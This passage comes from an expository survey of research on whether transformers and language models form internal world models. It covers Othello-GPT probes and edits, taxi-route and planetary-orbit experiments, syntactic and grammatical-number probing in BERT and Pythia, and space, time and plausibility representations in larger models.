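A model can also fail by treating an altered problem as a familiar one. In a standard test of reasoning about beliefs, a bag contains popcorn but its label says "chocolate", and Sam, who can't see inside, reads the label. GPT-3.5 correctly answered that Sam thinks the bag contains chocolate. In 2023, the psychologist Tomer Ullman made the bag transparent, so Sam could see the popcorn, but GPT-3.5 still gave the same answer. The familiar answer had apparently outweighed the change to the bag, much as the words "cure" and "disease" outweighed the fact that medication can't discover anything.

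Iman Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple ran a similar test with school mathematics in *GSM-Symbolic* (2024). In one problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, "but five of them were a bit smaller than average". The total is 190, but some models subtracted the small kiwis and answered 185. Adding irrelevant remarks like this one lowered models' accuracy by up to 65 percentage points. The drop was smallest for OpenAI's o1-preview, the company's first model to work through a problem at length before answering.

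Much better models have since replaced these. The altered problems are online, so newer models may also have been trained on them. A correct answer is therefore no longer good evidence of careful reading, and testers have to keep inventing new changes.

People make errors of the same kind. In 1983, Jonathan Evans and colleagues asked people whether conclusions followed logically from premises. Participants accepted 71% of the invalid arguments when the conclusion was believable, but only 10% when it wasn't. Ishita Dasgupta and colleagues found in 2022 that believability affected language models in a similar way.

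The closest human parallel to the transparent bag may be the question "How many animals of each kind did Moses take on the ark?" Many people answer "two", even though they can say that Noah built the ark when asked directly. They notice the mistake more often if the question names Adam, who has less in common with Noah than Moses does. This kind of error is therefore weak evidence that a person or a model lacks the information.

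## Small models trained on worlds the experimenter knows

A large model's answers don't reliably show what information it holds, so some researchers build a small world whose state they can compute exactly at every moment. They train a new model to predict sequences of events in that world without showing it the state, then look for the state inside the model. Shai and colleagues looked for belief states this way, but their sources had at most five hidden states, far fewer than a board game or a city's street map has.

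### Learning Othello from lists of moves

Two people play Othello on a board of 64 squares that starts with four discs in the centre. On each turn, a player puts down a disc so that one or more of the opponent's discs are trapped in a straight line between it and another of the player's discs. The trapped discs then change colour. For example, Black can open on C5, which traps White's disc on D5 between C5 and Black's disc on E5 and turns it black.

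In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained an eight-layer transformer, now known as Othello-GPT, on lists of Othello moves. Its vocabulary has 60 tokens, one for each square where a player can put a disc. The tokens are arbitrary integers, so nothing in the input indicates that C4 is next to C5 or that discs change colour. But whether a move is legal depends on who owns the discs around it, and a disc may have changed colour several times since a player put it down.

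One version of the network learned from 20 million synthetic games, in which a program chose legal moves at random. Another learned from most of a collection of about 140,000 championship games. On new games, the top prediction was an illegal move 0.01% of the time for the synthetic version, 5.17% for the championship version, and 93.29% for an untrained network.

There are far too many possible games to memorise, but Li and colleagues also tested directly whether the network relied on memorised games. They trained another copy on 20 million games that never began with C5, one of Black's four possible opening moves. On test sequences it had not been trained on, this copy's top prediction was illegal only 0.02% of the time. Some of the boards may have been familiar, because different openings can lead to the same position, but the network could not have been reproducing memorised games.

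### Reading the board from the network's states

To test whether the network tracked the discs, Li and colleagues trained probes to classify each square as black, white or empty. Some probes were linear, and others were small nonlinear neural networks. The table shows each kind's error rate at the layer where it did best.

| Network | Linear probe | Nonlinear probe |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 26.7% | 25.4% |
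| Trained on championship games | 23.6% | 9.4% |
| Trained on synthetic games | 20.4% | 1.7% |

Nonlinear probes did badly on the untrained network, even though its states also contain information about the moves, so the probes' own computation does not account for most of their success on the trained network. Li and colleagues concluded that the trained network represented the board in an essentially nonlinear form.

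*Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg, 2023) showed that earlier probes had used the wrong labels. Linear probes were 75% accurate when trained to classify each disc as black or white, and 99.6% accurate when trained to classify it as "mine" (belonging to the player about to move) or "yours".

A little arithmetic explains the difference. Let m be +1 for a disc that belongs to the player about to move and −1 for one that belongs to the opponent. Let t be +1 when it is Black's turn and −1 when it is White's. Then the colour of the disc is

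colour = m × t

with +1 for black and −1 for white. No weighted sum of m and t equals their product, so a linear probe can't compute the colour, whereas a nonlinear probe can. The network's choice of labels also suits the game, because the rules are the same for both players, so one set of weights can handle Black's moves and White's.

A failed probe may therefore mean only that the researcher looked for the information in the wrong form. Even a successful probe doesn't show that the network uses the information.

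### Changing a disc inside the network

Li and colleagues addressed this question by editing the network's internal state. If the probe read a white disc on E6, for example, they adjusted the state until the probe read a black one. They then let the network finish its computation and compared its predictions with the legal moves on the altered board. They had to repeat the edit at each later layer because attention kept bringing in information from earlier positions that they had not changed.

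If the altered board had eight legal moves, for example, the researchers took the network's top eight predictions and counted the illegal moves included and the legal moves left out. Measured against the altered board, the predictions averaged 2.68 errors before the edit and 0.12 after it. The average after the edit was 0.06 on boards that no legal game could produce, where memorised games would not have helped. This is strong evidence that the network uses its representation of the board to work out which moves are legal.

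Once Nanda and colleagues had found the right labels, the edit became much simpler. To turn an opponent's disc into one of the player's own, they added a fixed list of numbers to the state:

new state = old state + α × (the probe's direction for "mine" on that square)

where α sets the strength of the edit. The average error was 0.10, about the same as with the more complicated method. They could also remove a disc by adding the direction for "empty", with an average error of 0.02.

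But the network doesn't always need the whole board. Nanda and colleagues found that, from about the middle of a game, the correct moves were sometimes available at an earlier layer than the complete board. This became more common towards the end, when fewer squares are empty and each is more likely to be a legal move, so simpler cues may be enough. Editing the network's representation of the board late in the game still changed its predictions as expected, which suggests that it uses both the board and simpler cues.

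Othello-GPT is a single small network, so Yuan and Søgaard repeated the training with seven kinds of model, including Llama 2, Mistral and Qwen2.5, in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (2025). After training on all the synthetic games, every model's top prediction was illegal less than 0.1% of the time. With only 2,000 games, the error rates were 34% to 77%. When the models had to predict two moves in a row, the error rates were 3% to 6% even after full training.

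Yuan and Søgaard also found that a rotation could closely align the internal states of different models, in some cases without any information about which states corresponded. They regard this as a counterexample to Bender and Koller's argument and to Harnad's grounding problem. But all the models had learned from moves, so matching one model's states to another's does not connect either model to a board. The alignment is better evidence that different models organize their states similarly when they learn the same game.

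### A board computed by many small rules

A person following a game of Othello from a list of moves can apply one rule for trapping discs repeatedly, but the network seems to work differently. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (Singh, Wen and colleagues, 2025) describes a neuron, a small unit within a layer, that earlier researchers had found to follow its own rule. If a player has just moved to A4, and B4 and C4 are occupied, the neuron marks B4, C4 and D4 as the opponent's. This is a reasonable guess but not always right, because the disc on A4 may have trapped discs in another direction. Other parts of the network would then have to correct it.

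Singh and colleagues searched for such neurons automatically. For each neuron, they fitted a short series of yes-or-no questions about the board, such as whether E2 is empty, to predict how active the neuron would be. Using at most four questions at a time, they predicted the activity of 913 of the 2,048 neurons in layer 5 well (R² above 0.7).

They then switched off the neurons for one pattern, such as a particular diagonal that can make H3 a legal move. The move's probability fell below a tenth of its original value in 34% of cases where that pattern made the move legal, compared with 8% where a different pattern did. These figures exclude squares near the centre, where the results were poorer. The neurons therefore contribute to the moves that their rules describe, but the effect is far from complete. Mechanisms that carry changes of ownership from one move to the next also contribute,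 and these do not fit short rules.

Othello-GPT's small rules are compatible with a world model, because the definition requires only a match with the world that the system relies on, however the system computes it. The rules contribute to a record of the whole board, and the interventions show that later steps use this record. The rules would count against a world model if they produced the legal moves without using the record, as may happen late in the game.

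Applying many rules in parallel may also be the best method available to this kind of network. Nanda and colleagues point out that replaying a game one move at a time would take about 60 layers, and Othello-GPT has only eight.

The board record itself is also more orderly than a list of separate facts. Nanda and colleagues' probes used 192 unrelated directions, one for each of the three possible contents of each square. Lee, Viégas and Wattenberg (2026), in *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions*, tried a probe with one vector r for each square and one vector f for each of the three contents. It scores each combination by

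score(square, contents) = rᵀ B f

where B is a table of numbers that the probe computes from the network's current state. This probe was about 99% accurate with little more than half as many adjustable numbers. The vectors for the squares formed a curved surface on which the rows and columns of the board were in order. Edits based on the new probe also changed the predicted moves correctly, even for several squares at once. Lee and colleagues had built the division into squares and contents into their probe, so its success doesn't prove that the network keeps the two apart. But it does show that the 192 directions have a common structure.

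A collection of rules may still be less reliable than one general rule, because a network that learns each pattern separately may never learn the rare ones. Freeborn (2026), in *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems*, calls this kind of competence "fractured". In his account, a system can have a real but partial model of something if it has captured regularities that support reliable predictions, even if no single principle unites them. This seems a fair description of Othello-GPT, whose rules cover far more games than it could memorise.

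### Taxi routes through Manhattan

In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) argue that a high rate of legal moves is weak evidence for a world model. They imagine a game in which players drop discs into seven columns, each 1,000 squares high, until every column is full. A program that picks columns at random keeps no record of the board, yet its moves are legal in more than 99% of positions because columns are rarely full.

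They tested the argument with transformers trained on taxi routes. Each route had a starting point, a destination and a series of turns such as "N" or "SW", and the street map had 4,580 intersections. The researchers used real pick-up and drop-off points but generated the routes in three ways. Some were the shortest routes, others were the shortest after the researchers randomly changed street lengths to imitate varying traffic, and the rest were random.

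All three models predicted a valid next turn nearly 100% of the time, and probes recovered the taxi's current intersection with at least 91% accuracy. The model trained on shortest routes also found the true shortest route for 97% of new trips. To look for deeper errors, Vafa and colleagues compared a model's predictions after two different routes that led to the same intersection and had the same destination. The same turns are valid after both routes, so a model with an accurate map should accept the same continuations. They called this score "compression", and a perfect model would get 1. They also forced detours by replacing some of a model's turns with other valid turns chosen at random.

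| Training routes | Compression | Valid routes with no detours | With 1% of turns replaced | With 10% replaced | With 75% replaced |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | 0.10 | 99% | 69% | 8% | 0% |
| Shortest, with varied traffic | 0.05 | 96% | 52% | 3% | 0% |
| Random | 0.50 | 99% | 99% | 100% | 74% |

Vafa and colleagues then tried to draw the map implied by routes from the best model, which was trained on random routes. To fit its turns together, they had to add streets that ran in impossible directions and flyovers that crossed other streets. When they instead added random errors to correct routes at the model's error rate, the resulting map was much closer to the real one. They concluded that the model was very far from recovering the map of Manhattan.

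That conclusion now looks wrong for this model. Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026), in *World Modeling in Transformers*, examined the model's internal states and found an accurate map that the model used to choose its turns. At the best layer, they could identify 99.6% of the intersections from the state with at least 90% accuracy. They then changed the taxi's location in the state by subtracting the numbers for its true intersection and adding those for another one near the destination. In 93% of 200 tests, the model chose the turn that led to the destination from the new intersection. It never chose that turn without the edit, and chose it in 8% of tests when the researchers used the numbers for random intersections.

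The model also represented which streets connect which intersections, though less accurately. When Beckmann and colleagues inserted an intersection into the state and gave the model a turn, for 77% of streets the signal for the correct next intersection increased the most. Another part of the state indicated the direction of the destination. Setting it to north made the taxi head north. Erasing it left the turns legal but made the model much worse at reaching distant destinations.

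The model made errors mostly because it lost track of which intersection it was at. It represents over 4,500 intersections with 1,600 numbers, so the patterns for different intersections overlap. On a long trip, when the destination is still far away, the signal for the true intersection weakens, and another intersection's pattern can interfere. The model may then choose a turn that would be legal somewhere else. Such situations made up 0.1% of the training data but 5.4% of the test. Random errors added to correct routes would not reproduce such mistakes, which may be why Vafa and colleagues' check gave a much better map.

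Beckmann and colleagues also examined 146 pairs of routes from the compression test. The model's state indicated the correct intersection at the end of both routes in every pair, including 94 that failed the test. When they moved the destination farther away without changing the two routes, the score fell from 0.98 to 0.17. The test mostly measured whether the model could handle a long, unusual trip.

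When they strengthened the signal for the correct intersection after every turn, the share of trips without an illegal turn rose from 91.5% to 97.3%. In a test with forced detours, the model's success rate rose from 63% to 72%. The remaining failures may be due to an imperfect repair or to other weaknesses in the model. Either way, Vafa and colleagues were right that nearly perfect predictions on ordinary routes do not guarantee good performance on unusual ones.

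Their sceptical conclusion holds up much better for the other two models. Beckmann and colleagues could reliably identify only 13% of intersections in the model trained on shortest routes, and 17% in the one trained with varied traffic. Both models had a good sense of direction, and a model with that and a poor map can still find the shortest route across Manhattan nearly every time. Random routes turn in every direction at every intersection, so learning all the streets helps a model predict them.

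### Planets and the law of gravity

Johannes Kepler worked out in the seventeenth century that planets move in ellipses, which was enough to predict their positions. Isaac Newton later explained the ellipses by a force that also governs falling objects and the tides. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) asked whether a transformer that learns to predict orbits also learns the force that explains them.

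They trained a transformer on 10 million simulated sequences of planets' positions. Its predictions for new solar systems were almost perfect, with an R² above 0.9999. They then trained it further on a small number of examples to give the force on each planet. By Newton's law, this force is

F = G × m₁ × m₂ / r²

where m₁ and m₂ are the masses of the planet and the sun, r is the distance between them and G is a constant. The idea behind the test is that a learner reveals its assumptions when it has to generalise from little data. A model that already represented forces, or the quantities that determine them, should need few examples.

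The transformer predicted the forces badly. Vafa and colleagues trained it on more examples and used a program to search for the formula that best fitted its answers. They repeated the search on five sets of solar systems and got a different formula each time. One made the force proportional to cos(cos(2.19 × m₁)), which does not depend on distance. When they gave a comparison model the true masses, positions and velocities, the same search found Newton's law.

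The comparison model had an advantage. The transformer received only positions, and a planet's own mass has almost no effect on its orbit, so the transformer may have had no way to work out the full size of the force. But missing information about mass doesn't explain a formula without distance in it, because the force on any one planet should still vary with distance according to Newton's law.

Vafa and colleagues applied a similar test to models trained on Othello. When they trained these models further to output the board, the predicted boards were often wrong but had the same legal moves as the true ones. The models tended to treat two boards alike if the same moves were legal on both. Beckmann and colleagues found that the taxi model likewise has similar internal patterns for intersections with the same legal turns, but it still distinguishes those intersections. The similarity even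 helps, because a model that confuses two such intersections will still make a legal turn. So a model that tends to group states by their legal moves may still represent them in more detail.

Liu, Sanborn and colleagues argued in *From Kepler to Newton* (February 2026) that the orbit model had failed because of how it received its data. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 intervals, each with its own token. Each token starts as a random list of numbers, so the model starts with no information that interval 3,000 lies next to interval 3,001. It has to learn the layout of space from the data before it can work out distances.

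It had learned this layout only roughly. Liu and colleagues tried to recover the coordinates from the trained model's token vectors with a linear probe and got an R² of about 0.86. Points on a circular orbit came out as four blurred clouds. In a simpler experiment with points moving back and forth along a line, they measured how the error in the layout depended on the number of training tokens D and the number of intervals V:

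1 − R² ≈ 0.52 × V^1.33 / D^1.15

By this formula, doubling the number of intervals requires about 2.2 times as much data to keep the layout equally accurate.

Liu and colleagues therefore gave a new transformer the coordinates as ordinary numbers, but small errors in its predictions built up until the predicted planets flew off or fell into the sun. They fixed this by adding random noise to the earlier positions during training, so the model learned to handle slightly wrong inputs. It then predicted orbits better than a model that used tokens.

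With the last 100 positions as input, the model represented the shape of the orbit, which is how Kepler described planetary motion. Linear probes recovered the dimensions of the ellipse with an R² of about 0.998, but the force with only about 0.9. When the researchers limited the input to the last two positions, the probes recovered the force, which Newton used to explain the motion, with an R² of about 0.999, and the ellipse with about 0.9.

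The equations of motion suggest why. For a short time step Δt,

next position ≈ 2 × current position − previous position + acceleration × Δt²

The first two terms on the right give the place the planet would reach if it kept moving in a straight line at the same speed. The last term corrects for the sun's gravity. A model given only two positions can fill in the last term if it computes the acceleration, which is the force divided by the planet's mass. A model given 100 positions can fit an ellipse to them and continue along it.

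The model with the longer input predicted future positions more accurately, because an ellipse fitted to many points is less sensitive to noise. Training for accuracy alone would therefore favour Kepler's method over Newton's here. A model represented the force accurately only when Liu and colleagues withheld information that would have improved its predictions.

Their experiment doesn't fully answer Vafa and colleagues. They used simpler data, with one planet at a time, the same sun in every system and a single time step. They probed the model's internal states but didn't change them, so they didn't establish that the model uses the force to make its predictions. They also didn't train it on a few examples of forces and check whether it generalised correctly. But their results are good evidence that the original failure came partly from the format of the data, and they undermine any general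 claim that transformers can't represent forces.

### How much this says about models of ordinary text

Othello-GPT refutes the idea that a system trained only to predict the next symbol can contain only statistics about symbols. It received only form, in Bender and Koller's sense, yet it developed a representation of the board state, which never appeared in its input. This result doesn't establish that a language model has developed representations of the things people write about.

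In Othello, the list of moves fully determines the board, and every token changes it. Ordinary text leaves out most of a situation and contains mistakes, lies and fiction. Predicting a sentence often depends more on the writer's style or the topic than on the state of the world. A small model can also use all its capacity for one board or one city, while a language model has to divide its capacity among everything people discuss.

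The choice of training data may matter more. Models trained on random games or random routes formed much better representations than models trained on games played to win or routes chosen to save time. When Vafa and colleagues forced unexpected moves on the two versions of Othello-GPT, the one trained on random games still played almost perfectly, while the one trained on championship games failed immediately. But the random collections were also much larger, so the effects of randomness and size are hard to separate. Size doesn't explain everything, since the model trained on 31 million routes with varied traffic did no better than the one trained on 2.9 million shortest routes. People write for a purpose, so ordinary text is probably closer to the championship games, though large language models learn from far more varied material.

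Training on ordinary text doesn't seem to make the game easier to learn. Yuan and Søgaard trained some of their models from scratch and started others from versions already trained on language. When the number of games was limited, the models with language training often did worse. This suggests that any ability they had to keep track of a situation did not transfer readily to a new game in an unfamiliar notation, though it isn't evidence that they lacked representations of other things.

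Vafa and colleagues also tested existing chatbots on puzzles about seating three people in three seats. GPT-4 solved every puzzle when the clues fixed the whole arrangement. But when two sets of clues allowed the same arrangements, it often gave different answers for each set about which further statements were possible, and its compression score was only 0.21. The score may understate what GPT-4 represented, as it did for the taxi model, and much stronger models have since replaced GPT-4. Still, the result is a reason not to infer a consistent model of a situation from correct answers about it.

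Small models also suggest that we should not expect a large model to use only one kind of mechanism. Even Othello-GPT uses both a record of the board and shortcuts for the end of the game. In *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, Beckmann and Queloz (2025) argue that language models combine memorised passages and shallow cues with more general representations, and that researchers should ask which of these produces a given answer.

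Freeborn recommends separating the question of whether language models have a good model of language from whether that gives them a model of the world. The second question is much harder to test than whether a model represents the state of an Othello board, because no one can compute the true state of everything a text describes. But some things people write about, such as the locations of cities, are known precisely enough for researchers to look for them in a large model's internal states.

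## Inside models trained on ordinary text

Besides the locations of cities, researchers have looked inside large models for information about grammar, the plausibility of events and the truth of statements. So far, the evidence that models use such information is strongest for grammar. For city locations and plausibility, the evidence that models encode the information is much stronger than the evidence that they use it.

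### The shape of a sentence

Linguists often draw a sentence as a tree in which each word is connected to the word it depends on. In "The keys to the cabinet rust", "cabinet" depends on "to", "to" on "keys" and "keys" on "rust". "Cabinet" is next to "rust" in the text but three steps away in the tree, while "keys" is one step away. A model with access to these distances could find a verb's subject however many words came between them.

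Hewitt and Manning (2019), in *A Structural Probe for Finding Syntax in Word Representations*, looked for tree distances in BERT and in ELMo, a slightly earlier recurrent network. Their probe multiplies the states of two words, hᵢ and hⱼ, by a table of numbers B and measures how far apart the results are:

distance(i, j) = ‖B(hᵢ − hⱼ)‖²

They adjusted B until these distances matched the number of steps in the tree as closely as possible, using newspaper sentences that linguists had already analysed. The same B has to work for every pair of words in every sentence, so the probe has little capacity to compute the grammar itself. They then used the predicted distances to link the words of new sentences into trees and counted the correct links.

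The best BERT layer got 82.5% of the links right and ELMo got 77%. Linking each word to the next one scored 49%, and a version of ELMo with random weights in the layer that combines words scored 60%. The tree also took up few dimensions. Keeping more than 64 to 128 after the multiplication brought no improvement, although each BERT state had up to 1,024.

The probe may have relied partly on word meanings, since "eat" and "apple" are likely to be linked in any sentence that contains both. *Do Syntactic Probes Probe Syntax?* tested this with made-up words in grammatical sentences. With one probe, BERT's lead over a simple baseline shrank by 53%, though with another it was still 20 percentage points ahead. So BERT's states contain a good deal of sentence structure, but the original scores overstate how much of it is independent of meaning. Neither experiment tested whether BERT uses the tree.

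### Erasing singular and plural

Lasri, Pimentel and colleagues (2022), in *Probing for the Usage of Grammatical Number*, did test for use, with a simpler piece of grammar. They hid the verb in sentences from Wikipedia and checked whether BERT, which is trained to fill in blanks, gave the correct form a higher probability than the wrong one. They then trained a linear probe to read singular or plural from an internal state h and removed the direction it relied on:

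new state = h − (θ·h / ‖θ‖²) θ

where θ is the probe's list of weights. A second probe can often still find number in what remains, so they repeated the step until no linear probe could.

Erasing number from the subject made BERT worse at choosing the verb, but only in the first eight layers. Erasing it at the verb's position made BERT worse only from about the ninth layer on, so BERT had apparently moved the information from the subject to the verb's position by then. Most of it passed through other words. Accuracy fell by about 10 percentage points when the researchers stopped the verb's position from attending to the subject, but by up to 40 when they stopped every word from attending to the subject.

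Harding objected that erasure can destroy other information along with its target. Lasri and colleagues' experiment has a check against this. Nouns and verbs encoded number in different directions, and erasing the verb directions from a noun had almost no effect. The damage from erasing the noun directions therefore came from losing the noun's number rather than from losing just any part of the state. This is good evidence that BERT uses what the probe found.

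### Eighteen neurons and one attention head

Erasure shows that a model depends on some information, but not which parts of the network handle it. In *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit*, Yao, Boguraev and colleagues (2026) searched for those parts in Pythia-1b, a next-token predictor with a billion weights. They found a circuit, which is a small set of components that together perform a task. It consists of 18 neurons and one attention head, a unit that moves information between tokens.

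In "The key to the cabinet", ten of the neurons act at the word "key". They respond strongly to plural subjects, and respond to singular ones much as they do to words that aren't nouns. The attention head carries the result to "cabinet", where the model predicts the verb, and the other eight neurons adjust the scores of the verb forms. Nearly all of the head's contribution to agreement lies along a single direction.

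Normally, Pythia made the correct verb about 32 times as probable as the wrong one. When the researchers replaced the circuit's activity with its average over many sentences, the ratio fell to about 2. When they ran the model on "The key to the cabinet" but gave the circuit its activity from "The keys to the cabinet", the plural verb became about ten times as probable as the singular. The circuit had a similar effect on sentences from Wikipedia and sentences with relative clauses, but it failed when the researchers added an adverb at the end of the prompt. The researchers chose some of the neurons by hand, and other routes through the network carry part of the information.

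The circuit kept changing long after Pythia had learned the task. By step 2,000 of 143,000, the model got both verbs right in 99% of sentence pairs, compared with 95% at the end. Over the rest of training, the circuit shifted to a different attention head and generally to fewer neurons, a change that behavioural tests would have almost entirely missed.

Solinsky and Pakhomov (2026), in *Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models*, reached a similar conclusion using a different method, sparse autoencoders. These are separate networks that rewrite a model's internal state as a sum of a few features from a list of thousands. Removing the "plural" features from a plural subject made the smallest Pythia model produce singular verbs. Removing the "singular" features had less effect, which suggests that the model marks plurals and treats singular as the default. Results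 were similar in Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B. *Transformers converge to invariant algorithmic cores* (2026) also reports interventions on agreement in six base models, the largest with 32 billion weights.

Turning up one of Solinsky and Pakhomov's features made plural verbs more likely, so the feature seemed to be part of the model's mechanism for verb agreement. But in unaltered sentences such as "The man that the dogs chase", it tracked the number of the second noun, which has no bearing on the main verb. A feature can therefore affect the output when an experimenter changes it and still play no part in how the model normally solves the task.

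These findings don't show that the models have a fully general rule for agreement. The errors Pythia-1b still made at the end of training came in sentences where another noun differed in number from the subject. *Disaggregation Reveals Hidden Training Dynamics* (2025) notes that language models have trouble with agreement in the same complex sentences that people find hard, which may mean that the models rely on more specific patterns.

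### What did she buy?

In "What did she buy?", "what" is the object of "buy" even though it comes at the start. Linguists call "what" the filler and the empty place after "buy" the gap. Sentences such as "It was the gazelle that the lion ate" also have a filler and a gap, and many theories of grammar treat the two constructions as the same phenomenon. In *Causal Interventions Reveal Shared Structure Across English Filler-Gap Constructions*, Boguraev, Potts and Mahowald (2025) tested whether Pythia models also handle them as the same phenomenon.

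"I know who the man liked" can end there, whereas "I know that the man liked" needs an object such as "him". The researchers searched for a direction a in the model's states that controls this difference. Let s be the state from the sentence with a gap and b the state from the one without. The intervention is

new state = b + (a·s − a·b) a

which changes b only along a, to match s. If it works, the model should expect a full stop after "I know that the man liked".

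The search picks a direction because it has the desired effect, so success on the same kind of sentence is weak evidence. A better test was to learn the direction from six of the seven constructions and apply it to the one left out. The effect carried over to the left-out constructions much more strongly than to control tasks such as verb agreement. The models therefore use part of the same mechanism to handle gaps in sentences that look quite different.

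The sharing was far from complete. The effect was stronger when both sentences were about people ("who") or both about things ("what"), a distinction that matters little in most accounts of gaps. Directions learned from one-clause sentences transferred poorly to two-clause ones. Mechanisms from common constructions tended to work for rarer, similar ones too, as we would expect if models learned from frequent examples first and then extended what they had learned to rarer cases.

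### Maps and timelines

Word counts alone can produce a rough map of American cities, so we should expect to find some geography in a large language model. In *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, Gurnee and Tegmark (2023) looked for it on a much larger scale. They gave the names of places, people, works and events to base versions of Llama 2, recorded the model's internal state at the last token of each name, and trained linear probes to predict coordinates or dates. Nonlinear probes did hardly any better than linear ones.

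The table gives the results for the largest version, with 70 billion weights. The errors are based on ranking predicted positions by their distance from the real place. For example, the error for Paris is the share of places whose predicted positions are closer to the real Paris than the one predicted for Paris is. Guessing would give 0.5.

| Names | Number | R² | Error in the ordinary test | Error with a whole region or period left out of training |
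|---|---|---|---|---|
| Places worldwide | 39,585 | 0.91 | 0.071 | 0.164 |
| Places in the US | 29,997 | 0.86 | 0.121 | 0.188 |
| Places in New York City | 19,838 | 0.36 | 0.262 | 0.433 |
| Historical figures, by year of death | 37,539 | 0.84 | 0.115 | 0.119 |
| Songs, films and books | 31,321 | 0.89 | 0.105 | 0.122 |
| News headlines | 28,389 | 0.75 | 0.182 | 0.200 |

For the last column, Gurnee and Tegmark trained probes without any places from one country and tested them on that country. This addresses a serious objection, that the model might encode only which country each place is in. A probe could then learn to output France's coordinates for everything French and Japan's for everything Japanese. The result would look like a map, but the probe would have learned the geography from the researchers' labels.

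The probes did worse on countries left out of their training, but still much better than chance. They tended to put a country in the right direction from the others, though not in the right position. This is evidence against the model having only a separate label for each country, but labels for larger regions could produce the same result. If the model encoded that a place was Mediterranean, a probe could put an Italian town in roughly the right area without having trained on Italy. The probes did much better on dates, losing almost no accuracy for people who died in a century left out of training. In New York, the probes performed close to chance on a borough left out of training.

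To test whether the models use what the probes detect, the researchers looked for single neurons whose weights pointed in nearly the same direction as the probes. They fixed one "time neuron" in the smallest Llama 2 model at various values while the model completed sentences saying that a song, a film or a book "was written in 19". In all three cases, this changed which decade the model predicted as most likely. Switching off a "space neuron" affected the model's predictions in sentences about geography. In the worst case, the probability of "Europe" after a phrase about one of the tallest active volcanoes fell to about a seventh of its original value.

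So the model uses at least some of its information about dates, though the evidence comes from one neuron and three examples. The evidence that it uses a map is weaker, because a neuron that helps predict "Europe" might only indicate which continent a place is on. A test like Beckmann and colleagues' taxi test would move a city on the map and check whether the model's answers about distances and neighbouring towns changed to match. Gurnee and Tegmark did not try this, and they only conjecture that the model has a world model that draws on these maps.

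### Ice, snow, fire and yesterday

Michaelov and colleagues found that language models often give an impossible sentence a higher probability than an unlikely one if the impossible sentence's words fit the topic better. In *Is This Just Fantasy?*, Lepori, Hu and colleagues (2026) asked whether the models' internal states separate the two more reliably than these probabilities do. They used four categories of event: probable (chilling a drink with ice), improbable (with snow), impossible (with fire) and nonsensical (with yesterday).

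To separate probable from impossible events, they ran pairs of sentences that differed only in this way through a model and recorded the state at each full stop. They subtracted the "impossible" state from the "probable" one and averaged the results over all the pairs:

v = average of (h_probable − h_impossible)

They built a separate vector v for each pair of categories. To classify a new pair of sentences, they computed v·h for each sentence and labelled the one with the higher value as probable.

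Subtraction removes most of what the two sentences share, such as the topic of drinks. Averaging over many topics then cancels differences specific to ice or fire and leaves whatever consistently separates the categories. A sentence's probability is a single number that mixes plausibility with topic, word frequency and length. An internal state has thousands of numbers, so plausibility can have its own direction.

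Timing may matter too. When a model computes the probability of "fire", that word is not yet part of its input. By the full stop, the model has processed the whole sentence and may have encoded that the parts don't go together.

The researchers built the vectors from one set of sentences and tested them on others. The original impossible events broke laws of physics, for example, whereas some of the new ones broke laws of biology, such as someone being born with two wings. In models with at least 2 billion weights, the vectors matched or beat sentence probability on every pair of categories tested. They were also reliable on sentences designed to mislead, such as a pair in which either a traveller or a microscope funds scientific research, where the models usually gave the microscope version the higher probability. According to Brown University's *Do AI language models ‘understand’ the real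 world?*, the vectors could separate even improbable from impossible events with roughly 85% accuracy. Results for smaller models were mixed.

Lepori and colleagues found that models first separated nonsense from everything else, then probable events from impossible ones, then probable from improbable, and finally improbable from impossible. The distinctions appeared in this order as model size, layer depth and training time increased. Young children also have trouble telling improbable events from impossible ones, but this doesn't show that children and models learn the distinction in the same way.

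People often disagree about what is possible, so the researchers also tried to predict how many would call an event possible. They fitted a simple formula to people's answers about other events, using either three of the difference vectors or the sentence's probability as input. The table shows some of their examples for Gemma 2 9B.

| Someone is about to ... | People who said it was possible | Predicted from the vectors | Predicted from sentence probability |
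|---|---|---|---|
| stay awake for 5 hours | 100% | 94% | 59% |
| stay awake for 5 days | 53% | 67% | 63% |
| stay awake for 5 years | 5% | 25% | 60% |
| clean a road | 97% | 94% | 62% |
| clean a cloud | 5% | 9% | 57% |

The vectors also predicted better than probability across all the data. They supplied three numbers per sentence and probability only one, but that alone does not explain the difference, because three random directions also did worse than the vectors. A model trained on text thus holds information about where people's judgements become uncertain, which is much more detailed than a list of things that never happen.

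It is less clear what each vector tracks. The vector separating probable from improbable events matched people's ratings of how likely an event was. The one separating impossible from nonsensical events mostly matched how easily people could picture the sentence. This may be partly because the nonsense sentences had abstract nouns like "yesterday" or "sigh" where an object should go. But vectors that separated nonsense from possible events also worked on "The laptop bought the teacher", which has no abstract nouns.

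It remains uncertain whether models use these vectors. Lepori and colleagues added them to the states of two small models as they completed 30 sentences, and the continuations became stranger in the expected order. Gemma 2 2B normally named a tape measure as the tool for measuring furniture, but it named a telescope with the "impossible" vector and a word with the "nonsense" vector. Other examples failed. Llama 3.2 3B, for instance, still named a bat as the tool for hitting a ball despite the "nonsense" vector. The researchers measured strangeness by how improbable the unaltered model found each continuation, and many kinds of interference would produce improbable continuations. They compared the vectors only with no intervention, so a random vector of the same size might have had some of the same effect. They call this evidence preliminary, which seems right.

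### From Dallas to Austin

A person can name the capital of the state containing Dallas by recalling that Dallas is in Texas and then that the capital of Texas is Austin. A language model might do the same, or it might have memorised a link between "Dallas" and "Austin", since the two names often appear together. Both methods give the same answer, so researchers have to look inside the model to tell them apart.

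In 2024, Adly Templeton and colleagues at Anthropic found a feature in Claude 3 Sonnet that was most active when the input concerned the Golden Gate Bridge, in any language and even in images. As Beckmann and Queloz recount, when the researchers fixed the feature at ten times its normal maximum and asked the model about its physical form, Claude answered that it was the bridge. This shows that the feature affects what the model writes, but such an extreme setting reveals little about how the model uses the feature to answer an ordinary question.

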